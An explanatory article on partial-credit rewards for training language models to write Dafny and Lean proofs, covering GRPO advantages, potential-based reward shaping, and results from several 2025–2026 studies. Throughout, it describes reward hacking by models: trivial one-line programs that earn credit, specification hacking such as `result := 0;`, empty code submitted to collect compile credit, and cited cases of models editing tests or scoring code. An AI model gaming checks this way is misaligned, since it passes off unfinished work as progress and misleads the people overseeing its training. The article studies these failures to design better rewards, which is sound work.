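# Partial credit as a training reward for machine-checked proofs, and how models exploit it

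## Proof checkers, reinforcement learning and the reward for a finished proof

A proof checker is a program that decides whether a formal proof is complete and correct. Mathematicians use proof checkers on theorems, and software engineers use them for formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its requirements on every possible input. AI developers also use them to train language models. The model writes a proof, the checker accepts or rejects it, and the training procedure makes whatever led to acceptance more likely next time. A model that fails at almost everything learns very little this way, so developers often add partial credit, a reward for rejected attempts that seem to make some progress. However, a model can often make an attempt look promising with less effort than it would take to get closer to a proof.

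Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, traces formal verification to the 1960s, when Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and others worked out logical methods for reasoning about programs. With today's proof assistants, such as Lean, the user constructs the proof and the tool checks every step. With verification languages, such as Dafny and Verus, the user attaches the proof to the program text and an automatic solver handles the routine logic. The word "verifier" covers both kinds of tool. Both require a lot of work from the user. Tan puts the usual ratio of proof to code in published projects at between 3:1 and 10:1, which is a large part of why people want language models to write the proofs.

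### A small verified program

The following Dafny method looks for a number in an array. It is adapted from Dafny's introductory guide.

```dafny
method Find(xs: array<int>, target: int) returns (pos: int)
  // SPECIFICATION
  ensures 0 <= pos ==> pos < xs.Length && xs[pos] == target
  ensures pos < 0 ==> forall j :: 0 <= j < xs.Length ==> xs[j] != target
{
  // IMPLEMENTATION
  pos := 0;
  while pos < xs.Length
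    // PROOF ANNOTATIONS
    invariant 0 <= pos <= xs.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> xs[j] != target
  {
    if xs[pos] == target { return; }
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
  pos := -1;
}
```

The specification is the formal statement of what the program must guarantee. Here it consists of two postconditions, claims that must hold whenever the method returns. One requires a non-negative answer to be a position in the array that holds the target, and the other requires the target to be absent from the array if the answer is negative. A specification can also contain preconditions, which the caller must make true before the call. `Find` needs none because it works on any array.

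The implementation is the code that runs. It starts at position 0, steps forward, stops at a match, and returns −1 if the loop reaches the end.

The two `invariant` lines are proof annotations that help the verifier and don't affect what the program computes. Dafny needs them because it cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will run. After the loop ends, the only facts about it that the solver can use are that the loop condition is false and the invariants hold. The second invariant in `Find` is that no element before `pos` equals the target. When `pos` reaches the array's length, this invariant covers the whole array, so the postcondition about negative answers follows.

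Dafny derives a list of proof obligations from these three ingredients and sends them to a solver called Z3. The obligations are logical claims that Dafny must prove before it accepts the program. According to Dafny's documentation, they include showing that every postcondition holds just before a return, that every precondition holds at the point of call, that every invariant holds before the loop starts and after each pass, and that each array access or division is legal. Dafny must also prove that the loop terminates.

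### What the verifier reports on failure

Without its two loop invariants, `Find` still computes the right answer, but Dafny rejects it. Dafny reports that it can't prove a postcondition, because nothing in the program text establishes that the loop examined every element. Restoring the invariant about the elements already searched replaces this error with an index-out-of-range error in the invariant itself, because nothing yet keeps `pos` within the array. The method verifies once the bound on `pos` is also restored. Restoring the first invariant therefore brought the proof closer to completion, but the number of errors stayed at one.

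A failure report lists the obligations that failed, with the kind and location of each. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of a model annotating a method that decides whether a key occurs exactly once in an array. The model's first attempt included an invariant that the running count never exceeds one, which is false for any array with duplicates. Dafny reported that it could not prove a postcondition at line 3 and that the loop does not maintain an invariant at line 9. Two attempts later, all the annotations were true, but Dafny still failed on an assertion at line 24. The solver had not established that "the first `i` elements" are "the whole array" when `i` equals the array's length. Stating that equality explicitly completed the proof.

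So an error may mean that the program does not match the claims about it, or that the solver cannot find a proof of something true. According to the guide, telling these apart can be difficult. The error report can also give much less detail than in this example. When the solver runs out of time, Dafny by default names only the definition the solver was working on.

### Tactics, subgoals and lemmas in Lean

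In Lean the user, or the model, builds the proof one command at a time. Each command is a tactic, and it acts on a goal, the statement still to prove together with the assumptions available. Lean's reference manual describes the possible outcomes. A tactic can fail, or it can succeed and leave behind some number of further goals, known as subgoals. If it leaves none, the goal is closed. A short example proves that "p and q" implies "q and p":

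```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The tactic `constructor` splits the goal "q and p" into the subgoals "q" and "p". Each `exact` then closes one subgoal with the matching half of the assumption `h`. The tactics build a proof term, and the kernel, a core part of Lean, checks that term independently of the tactics.

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) distinguish a tactic's validity from its usefulness. A tactic that raises no error is sound as a local step, whether or not it helps to close the proof.

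Longer proofs in either family use lemmas, auxiliary statements that have their own proofs. Dafny's documentation, for instance, proves that *b* to the power 1 equals *b* using two smaller lemmas, that *b* to the power 0 is 1 and that multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Proving a well-chosen lemma can be most of the work in a hard proof, but a lemma can also be true and proved yet irrelevant to the theorem.

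People who write long proofs also need a way to postpone parts of them. In Lean they write `sorry`, a tactic that closes the current goal without proving it. The file still compiles, with a warning. The Lean community's *Mathlib Manual*, the handbook to Lean's mathematical library, explains how to check for a hidden `sorry` by listing the axioms a theorem depends on. A hidden `sorry` appears in that list as `sorryAx`, which, as the *Lean 4 (Meta)programming Cookbook* shows, can prove any statement. Dafny's equivalent is the `assume` statement, which adds a claim to the solver's stock of facts without proof. Both are legitimate tools for a person drafting a proof, but they also give a model in training an obvious way to cheat.

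### The verifier as judge

In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, a rule assigns each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more probable. When a verifier supplies the reward, nobody has to grade the attempts by hand. Passing a verifier is also a stronger guarantee than passing a test suite, since a program can pass its tests and be wrong on every input they leave out. The simplest scheme, a pass-or-fail reward, gives 1 if the verifier accepts the whole submission and 0 otherwise.

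Most of the work on this subject uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts with one another. For each problem it samples a group of attempts, scores them, and gives attempt *i* the advantage

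$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage sets the direction and strength of the update. A positive value makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative value makes it less likely. In the basic version every token of the attempt receives the same advantage, so a good opening and a disastrous last line share one number.

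If one of the 8 attempts in a group verifies, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. With four successes, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a success gets a larger advantage when it is rare, though at least one attempt must succeed.

### When every attempt fails

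If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. The same happens when all eight succeed, though by then the model has less left to learn.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that eight independent attempts all fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92.3%. Out of 1,000 groups of eight, about 923 therefore yield no signal, although the verifier must check all 8,000 attempts. The table gives the share of groups that contain both a success and a failure, for several success rates and group sizes.

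| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 33.7% | 96.2% |
| 20% | 58.9% | 83.2% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.2% | nearly 100% |

*DRIFT* (2026) uses the 83.2% figure to identify the problems on which GRPO is reliable, those with success rates between 20% and 80%. Training on verified programming often starts well below that range. In Tan's first Dafny experiment, the verified reward was 2.2% at the start of training. If every problem had that success rate, about one in six groups of eight would contain a success.

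In real training runs, more groups tend to lack signal than the arithmetic suggests, because success rates differ so much between problems. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. With groups of two, 56% of groups would have had no signal if every problem had the model's average success rate, but they measured 90%. The model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved another 22.5%, and neither kind can produce a mixed group. With groups of four, 69% of the 800 groups they logged were uniform, and most of those contained only failures. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the hard end of this distribution the dead zone and notes that more sampling cannot help where the success rate is exactly zero.

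Several remedies leave the reward unchanged. Larger groups catch more of the rare successes, but the computing required grows in proportion. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model part of a reference solution to start from, and *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) adds guided attempts when the unguided ones have all failed. Nie and colleagues replace the group mean with a fixed reference point, so that a failure counts against the model even when every other attempt also failed. This helped a great deal with small groups. None of these remedies distinguishes one failure from another, although failures in verified programming differ enormously. A correct search program that lacks one invariant scores 0, the same as a file that does not parse.

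### Partial credit and reward hacking

Partial credit distinguishes between such failures. As a toy example, suppose an attempt at `Find` earns half a point for each of the specification's two postconditions that the verifier can prove. The search without invariants now earns 0.5, because Dafny can prove the postcondition about non-negative answers but not the one about negative answers. An attempt with neither postcondition proved earns 0. If two attempts in a group of eight earn 0.5 and the other six earn 0, the two get an advantage of about +1.73 and the rest about −0.58. Without partial credit, all eight would have earned 0 and the group would have provided no training signal.

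Two finished proofs in the same group would have received the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward, so when there is no finished proof for comparison, half a point, or even a hundredth of a point, pushes the model as hard as a full point would. (*Max Out GRPO Signal* uses a variant that skips the division, which keeps the scale.) Setting partial credit low therefore gives no protection in groups where no proof verifies, which are the groups developers introduced it for.

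Replacing the whole body of `Find` with the single line `pos := -1;` gives a method that never looks at the array. The postcondition about non-negative answers holds trivially because the answer is always negative, and the program earns 0.5, the same as a real search that lacks only its invariants. It is also far easier to write. This is reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines as earning high reward through weaknesses in the evaluation instead of by doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as maximizing a proxy measure without meeting the purpose behind it. Neither definition requires intent. A model may write the one-line program by accident, and training will then make it more common.

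Pass-or-fail rewards can also be hacked. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the evaluation organization METR, describes models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. With a verifier, a model can similarly weaken a postcondition until it is trivial or `assume` the claim it was meant to prove. Ma and colleagues guard against both with an integrity audit, which checks that the submission kept the given specification and assumed nothing it was meant to prove. But the one-line `Find` would pass such an audit, because it leaves the specification unchanged, assumes nothing, and is rewarded for a postcondition that Dafny did prove. The fault lies in treating that postcondition as half of the job.

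The theory of reward shaping bears on whether a reward can be dense enough to learn from and still be given only for real progress. It gives conditions under which extra reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A toy reward like this one, given for whatever state an attempt ends in, does not automatically meet those conditions.

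## When extra reward changes which behaviour is best

Reward shaping adds extra reward to a task's original reward to speed up learning. It caused problems long before language models wrote proofs. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) lists similar cases, including a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the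 ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

More training would not have helped either agent, because the extra reward had changed which behaviour was best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which kinds of extra reward can never change which behaviour is best.

### Paying for the change in a score

The theorem treats a task as a series of steps. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, moves to the next state and receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the largest expected total reward. For a model writing a proof, the state is the problem plus everything written so far, an action adds more text, and the task reward is the verifier's verdict at the end. One complete attempt is called an episode.

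Ng and colleagues attach a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to every state *s*. For a move from *s* to *s′* they add the shaping reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Language model researchers commonly set γ to 1, which makes the shaping reward just the change in potential.

Klassen illustrates the difference this makes with a row of four states leading to a goal. Every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each move to the right. A step right now earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so each round trip gains 1, and an agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one that goes to the goal. Now suppose the extra reward is instead the change in potential, and the four states have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step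 right still earns an extra 3, but a step back loses an extra 3, so the round trip loses 2, as it did without shaping.

The general proof adds up the shaping reward over an episode that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. With γ = 1 and three steps, the sum is

$$\big(\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\big(\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)=\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials in the middle cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For *N* steps and any γ, this leaves $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$. If the episode never ends and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero. If every episode ends in the same final state, that state's potential can be set to zero. Either way, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent can't affect its starting state. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.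 As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

### What the theorem does and does not forbid

The result also has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection that relies on the theorem, restates in full. If a shaping reward is not a difference of potentials, then there is some task, defined by its state transitions and reward, in which no policy that is optimal with the shaping is optimal without it. This is a worst-case claim, so a shaping reward of another form may be harmless in the task at hand, but its designer has to know something about the task to be sure.

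Knowing which moves are possible doesn't help the designer much. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, proved that the converse still holds when the designer can rule out some transitions, as long as different actions can lead to the different states that remain reachable. Text generation meets this condition, since different tokens produce different texts. Knowing the task reward helps more. A developer who trains against a verifier knows that the task reward is 0 or 1 and arrives only at the end, so some schemes outside the theorem may also be safe.

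Potential-based shaping can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Ng and colleagues suggested using, as the potential, an estimate of the total reward that an optimal policy would still collect from each state. In one of their experiments, an agent had to pick up four flags in order before reaching a goal, and the potential rose with the number of flags collected. Counting the lemmas a model has proved is closely related to counting flags.

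Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why shaping speeds up learning. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table estimating the future reward for each action in each state, and corrects the estimates after every move. Wiewiora compares a learner that receives potential-based shaping with one that receives none but starts with Φ(*s*) added to every estimate for state *s*. Given the same experiences, they make identical corrections, because γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) enters the first learner's correction through the reward and the second's through its starting estimates. Their estimates for a state therefore always differ by Φ(*s*), which is the same for every action, so under the usual rules for choosing actions the two learners also behave identically.

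This kind of shaping thus amounts to an initial guess at how good each state is. A good guess saves time, but Wiewiora warns that starting with estimates below the true values can make the time to first reach a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. GRPO, however, keeps no estimates for individual states, so the potential has nothing to initialise.

### The state in which an attempt ends

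The argument above relied on the last potential dropping out of the total reward. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping can change which behaviour is best when episodes end in different states. In its example, an agent chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent gets a higher shaped reward by choosing the state whose original reward is 0.

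Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, so the agent loses on the last step any potential it gained along the way. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers who learn the potential from data instead of writing it by hand have to impose this condition explicitly, because training will not necessarily produce it.

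A proof attempt can end in almost any state, and partial credit usually rewards the state it ends in. In the theorem's notation, the half point that the toy reward for `Find` gives for one proved postcondition is Φ($s_N$), which has to be zero. A truly potential-based version would give 0.5 when the model writes `pos := -1;` and take 0.5 away when the model submits. It would do the same to the honest search that lacks its invariants, so the exploit and real partial progress would both end with zero reward. Only a verified program would end with any reward, the 1 from the verifier.

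Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, ran into the same difficulty in tasks that reward only reaching a goal. With a zero potential at the end, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, so the agent cannot tell which came closer. They gave up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy, and trained two learners on the same experience. One receives the shaping reward and decides what to try, while the other learns only from the task reward and is the one they keep. This recovers the optimal policy in the long run, but it needs an algorithm that can learn from behaviour very different from its own, whereas GRPO learns from attempts the model has just generated.

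### Why the safe kind cancels in GRPO

All attempts in a GRPO group start from the same problem, so they share $s_0$. If the shaping is potential-based and the final potential is zero, attempt *i* earns $r_i - \Phi(s_0)$ instead of $r_i$. The group's mean falls by the same amount and its standard deviation does not change:

$$A_i' = \frac{\big(r_i-\Phi(s_0)\big)-\big(\text{mean}(r)-\Phi(s_0)\big)}{\text{std}(r)} = A_i$$

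If all eight attempts in a group fail, each still has an advantage of zero. This is true for any potential, even one that perfectly measures how close each attempt came to succeeding.

Potential-based shaping leaves the exact advantage of each action unchanged even when every step gets its own reward and the differences reach the training algorithm before they cancel. The exact advantage is the action's expected future reward minus the average for the state, and Klassen's identities show that shaping lowers both by Φ(*s*). Shaping can therefore only matter where the estimates are inexact. *PGPO* (2026), a method for tasks with many turns, estimates potentials from group statistics and uses their one-step differences directly as part of the advantage. The differences don't cancel because they are never summed over the episode, but the theorem is about totals and no longer covers the result.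 Rewards for individual Lean tactics, which a later section covers, need the same scrutiny.

In ordinary GRPO, where each attempt has a single total reward, partial credit that scores some failed attempts higher than others must fall outside Ng and colleagues' guarantee. This doesn't necessarily make it harmful, since the converse of the guarantee concerns the worst case, but a developer has to work out which behaviour the new reward favours.

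### Settling for a partial proof

Suppose a model can reliably produce a partial proof worth 0.8. It could instead attempt the full proof, which succeeds 30% of the time and earns 1. A failed attempt leaves a mess worth only 0.2. The expected reward for attempting the full proof is

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$$

which is well below 0.8. With a pass-or-fail reward the comparison would have been 0.3 against 0. Partial credit has reversed the order, and training will now move the model towards proofs that it never finishes.

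A completion bonus, an extra payment for a proof that the verifier accepts in full, can reverse it again. With a bonus of 2 the full proof is worth 3, and attempting it is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 1.04. The smallest bonus that works depends on the chance of success *p*. With these numbers it is 0.6/*p* − 0.8, which is 1.2 at a success rate of 30%, 5.2 at 10% and 59.2 at 1%. Without any bonus, the model should try for the full proof only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. The problems on which developers most want partial credit are the hard ones, where *p* is small, so a fixed bonus that looks generous on average can be far too low there. (A later section describes a bonus that developers have used in practice.)

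*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a simpler kind of partial credit, a reward for correct formatting even when the answer is wrong. Its analysis predicts that a model will exploit this reward on problems where correct answers are rare and the format is easy to follow.

The bonus for a full proof also changes how GRPO treats partial proofs when at least one attempt succeeds. Take a group of eight with one full proof, two partial proofs at 0.8 and five poor attempts at 0.2. Without a bonus, the advantages are about +1.68 for the full proof, +1.07 for each partial proof and −0.76 for each poor attempt. A bonus of 2 raises the full proof's advantage to +2.54 and lowers each partial proof's to +0.11. Any bonus above 2.8 makes the partial proofs' advantage negative, so training moves the model away from them. In a group with no full proof, no attempt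 collects the bonus, so training still favours the partial proofs.

### Tiny rewards at full strength

Making the partial credit small does not solve this either, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If four failed attempts earn 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12, the mean is 0.105 and the standard deviation is about 0.0087, so the best attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73. A finished proof gets the same advantage in a group with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1.

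*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes the option of omitting the division by the standard deviation. The advantages in the two groups are then 0.015 and 0.75, a ratio of 1 to 50, which is also the ratio of the rewards.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested the effect of a small extra reward on simulated household tasks, not on proofs. The agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task. It also predicted what it would observe next, and each step added 0.1 times the change in the accuracy of that prediction to its reward. This extra reward could total at most 0.1 per episode. A 4-billion-parameter model trained without it succeeded on 49.5% of tasks towards the end of training. With the extra reward, success fell to about 1%. The model trained this way made perfect predictions because it kept to situations where nothing surprising happened.

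Runs with the coefficient reduced from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 also collapsed. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to 51.6%. Keeping the division but discarding every group in which all attempts failed gave 39.6%, so much of the damage came from those groups. The prediction reward didn't improve success even without the division, since a run with neither reached 52.6%.

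Wang's reward looked potential-based but was not, because the score measured the model's own predictions, which are not a fixed function of the state, and because the software normalised the rewards of individual steps before they could cancel. Proof rewards given once per attempt would not behave exactly the same way, but the algebra is the same for any group whose rewards differ only in partial credit. Wang also tried random rewards with the same variance that the model could not influence. These cut success to 23.4% but did not cause a complete collapse. Amplified noise therefore slows learning, but the complete collapse needed a reward that the model could raise by its own actions, as it can with most partial credit for proofs.

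The same algebra undermines another common safeguard, fading out the shaping reward during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, PIES, which steadily lowers the shaping coefficient to zero so that training ends on the task reward alone. If GRPO cancels the coefficient in groups without a success, lowering it has little effect there until it is practically zero. In Wang's run with a slow fade, performance began to fall when the coefficient was already down to about 0.068, and it did not recover after the coefficient reached zero. A faster fade, completed before the decline set in, ended at 40.1%.

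### Rewards for plausible but wrong reasoning

Many developers of mathematical models use a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) looked for incentives to exploit such scores in VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 worked answers to 5,750 exam-style questions. Each line of reasoning is labelled +1 if good and −1 if poor, and each final answer is marked right or wrong. They summed the labels for each attempt, added the reward if the final answer was correct, and checked which attempt at each question had the highest total.

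The attempt with the highest total reward was often wrong. Wrong answers with the highest total made up 3.2% of all attempts and correct ones made up 7.4%, so about 30% of the top-scoring attempts were wrong. Another 44.8% of attempts were correct but did not have the highest total. Some of these will have scored below a longer correct answer, which is less worrying. The total grows with length because it is a sum, so a wrong answer with eight good lines earns 8, while a correct answer with three earns 4, including 1 for being correct. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites work that identifies this kind of summing as a main cause of the problem and finds that scoring by the minimum of the future rewards reduces it considerably.

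Forbes and colleagues recomputed the reward totals under two corrections. Under both, every correct answer tied for the highest total, and no wrong answer reached it. They did not train a model on these rewards.

The first is a version of Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which subtracts the attempt's average label from each line's label. For example, labels of +1, +1, +1 and −1 average 0.5, so they become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The corrected labels always sum to zero, so an attempt's total is exactly the reward for its final answer. The perfect result therefore follows from arithmetic and would have been the same for any dataset. The cancellation also still occurs with GRM, so in episode-level GRPO, training with it is the same as training on a pass-or-fail reward. GRM can still shift credit between lines of one attempt if the algorithm rewards them separately.

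The second correction, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), is not potential-based. It relies on correct answers earning 1 and wrong ones earning 0. At the start of a problem, it raises every correct attempt's total to that of the best correct attempt, and lowers any wrong attempt that would match or beat that total to just below it. Other wrong attempts keep their totals. The table applies both corrections to an invented group of four attempts whose lines are all labelled good. It shows each total, with the GRPO advantage in brackets, and assumes that ADOPS leaves a margin of 0.01.

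| Attempt | Uncorrected | GRM | ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 3 lines | 4 (−0.11) | 1 (+1.00) | 4 (+0.58) |
| Correct, 2 lines | 3 (−0.55) | 1 (+1.00) | 4 (+0.58) |
| Wrong, 8 lines | 8 (+1.65) | 0 (−1.00) | 3.99 (+0.57) |
| Wrong, 2 lines | 2 (−0.99) | 0 (−1.00) | 2 (−1.73) |

ADOPS avoids the cancellation because the two wrong attempts have different totals. However, the long wrong answer gets nearly the same advantage as the correct ones. ADOPS guarantees only that no wrong attempt ranks first, and GRPO reinforces every attempt with an above-average total.

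A group with no correct attempt has no correct total to set the limit. If the missing value counts as zero, the lowest the definition allows, the limit is just under 1. The two wrong attempts in the table would then tie at 0.99 and provide no signal. Only attempts with totals below the limit would remain distinct.

Partial credit for proofs is often the share of the work done, from 0 to 1, so an unfinished proof normally scores below the limit already. ADOPS would leave such credit unchanged. This keeps all the signal but adds no protection, because a finished proof already scored more than an unfinished one.

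Partial credit can lead a model to prefer a partial proof even when a full proof earns more. Suppose a full proof earns 1 and a safe partial proof earns 0.8. The best possible policy still writes the full proof every time, so the optimum has not moved. But a model that succeeds at the full proof only 30% of the time earns more on average by settling for the partial one. Potential-based shaping would prevent this because, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, it preserves the order of returns across all policies, including the mediocre ones a model passes through during training. The same property makes the shaping reward cancel in GRPO.

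## Credit for code that compiles but does not verify

The simplest kind of partial credit depends on how far an attempt gets before the tools reject it. A Dafny program first has to parse, which means it follows the language's grammar. It then has to compile, which also requires its names to be defined and its types to be consistent. Dafny tries to prove that the code meets its specification only after these checks pass. A staged reward gives a little for code that parses or compiles and much more for code that verifies. This adds almost no computation, since the tools run these checks anyway.

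Compiling has little to do with proving, though. An empty method body can compile, and so does the one-line version of `Find` that always returns −1. Suppose that code which compiles without verifying earns *w*, and verified code earns 1. A model that always submits a dummy program, one that is sure to compile, earns *w* every time. A real attempt verifies with probability *p*, fails to compile with probability *c*, and otherwise also earns *w*. It does better than the dummy on average only if

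$$p + w\,(1-p-c) > w, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{w}{1-w}\,c$$

If *w* is 0.1, a real attempt earns more on average than a dummy only when its chance of verifying is more than a ninth of its chance of failing to compile. If *w* is 0.2, the threshold is a quarter. A model whose real attempts fail to compile 60% of the time therefore needs a success rate above 6.7% when *w* is 0.1 and above 15% when *w* is 0.2. Real programs are longer than dummies and have more places for an error, so the dummy's advantage in reward is greatest when a model is still learning the language.

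### A tenth of a point for compiling

Tan used a staged reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on 618 programming problems from the APPS collection that had been translated into Dafny. Each prompt contained an English description, a formal specification, sometimes a few helper functions, and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it changed the preconditions or postconditions or used certain commands that switch off or bypass verification.

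On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at the best checkpoint. Tan reports this as an increase in verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%. Every program that compiled without verifying earned 0.1, so these percentages are not pass rates. The average of 0.022 could have come from 22% of the programs compiling and none verifying. A model that submitted only dummy programs that compiled would have averaged 0.1, more than four times the average before training.

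At the best checkpoint, however, most of the average reward of 0.581 must have come from programs that Dafny accepted. Even if every program that failed to verify had compiled and earned 0.1, at least 53.4% of programs must have verified, since 0.534 + 0.1 × 0.466 = 0.581. Partial credit therefore contributed at most 0.047 to the average.

Some of the accepted programs did not do what the task asked. Tan read the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks at each checkpoint. The model quickly began adding less code to each prompt, and its answers settled into short, repeated forms. In one task, Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the answer be non-negative. The model wrote `result := 0;` and earned the full reward. This is specification hacking, which means exploiting or creating a specification too weak to require the intended behaviour.

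In another task, about the area of a farm, the prompt included a helper function that computed the answer, and the postcondition required the result to equal that function's value. The model just called the function. Tan classes this as specification hacking too, although the resulting program is correct, unlike the one for Cowbell Packing. The model gets a full reward without working anything out, so training on such tasks teaches it little about writing or proving programs.

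Tan also saw a drift towards templates that compile but do not verify, and attributes it to the 0.1 credit. Tan describes this effect as weaker than the other two. Five logged tasks are too few to show how common any of the three effects was across the held-out set.

### Training on better specifications

Tan then looked for better tasks in all of Vericoding, the benchmark that had supplied the APPS tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task on difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the English description, and how much of the solution the specification revealed. Of the 2,334 Dafny tasks, 1,149 passed the filter. Only 196 of the 677 APPS tasks passed, although some of the others may have failed only because they were too easy. The filter still allowed a small amount of leakage.

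Training on the filtered tasks went much less well. The average held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end. If the same reward levels applied, at least 16.3% of programs verified at the peak, but possibly none did at the end. The final reward is very close to the 0.1 that a model would earn if all its programs compiled and none verified, but it would also fit a model that verified almost 10% of its programs and failed to compile the rest. Tan does not distinguish between these cases, so the 9.7% that the thesis's abstract gives as the verified pass rate is an upper limit on that rate.

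A third experiment used the same filtered tasks with a larger model of 30 billion parameters. The model could try each task up to four times and saw Dafny's error messages after every failure. Code that verified on the first attempt earned 1, and each further attempt reduced the reward by a quarter, to 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42. Code that compiled without verifying still earned 0.1. Badly formatted output now lost 0.1, and changing the specification or bypassing verification lost 0.5.

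By the end of training, this model verified 31.1% of held-out tasks within four attempts. The larger model's rate before training was 5.4%, which is a fairer starting point than the 9.7% used in the abstract. The 9.7% and 31.1% figures come from models of different sizes, with different numbers of attempts, and one of them includes partial credit. Tan acknowledges that this comparison is confounded.

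The model improved more at compiling than at proving. The share of attempts that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, while the share that verified rose from 1–2% to about 10%. These figures understate the success rate per task, because attempts at a task stop once it is solved, while an unsolved task counts as four failures. Even so, more than half of all attempts late in training compiled but did not verify.

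The model also made little use of the error messages. Of 320 logged attempts at held-out tasks, each with up to four tries, 90 succeeded, 87 of them on the first try. In the training logs, 558 attempts began with a failure, and in 293 of these the model later replaced its code with something empty or nearly empty. In one case, it first wrote a real loop with an invariant that Dafny could not prove, then submitted an empty pair of braces, which compiled but failed verification. Under the reward levels above, the empty braces earned 0.1, at least as much as the loop.

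### Programs that print "0"

Tan did not train a comparison model without the 0.1, so it is unclear how much difference the partial credit made. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues made that comparison in *Agnostics* (2025), although with ordinary tests instead of a proof checker. They trained Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to solve programming-contest problems in Lua. Their normal reward was 1 for a program that passed all its tests and 0 for anything else. In two further runs, a program that finished without an error but printed the wrong output earned 0.2.

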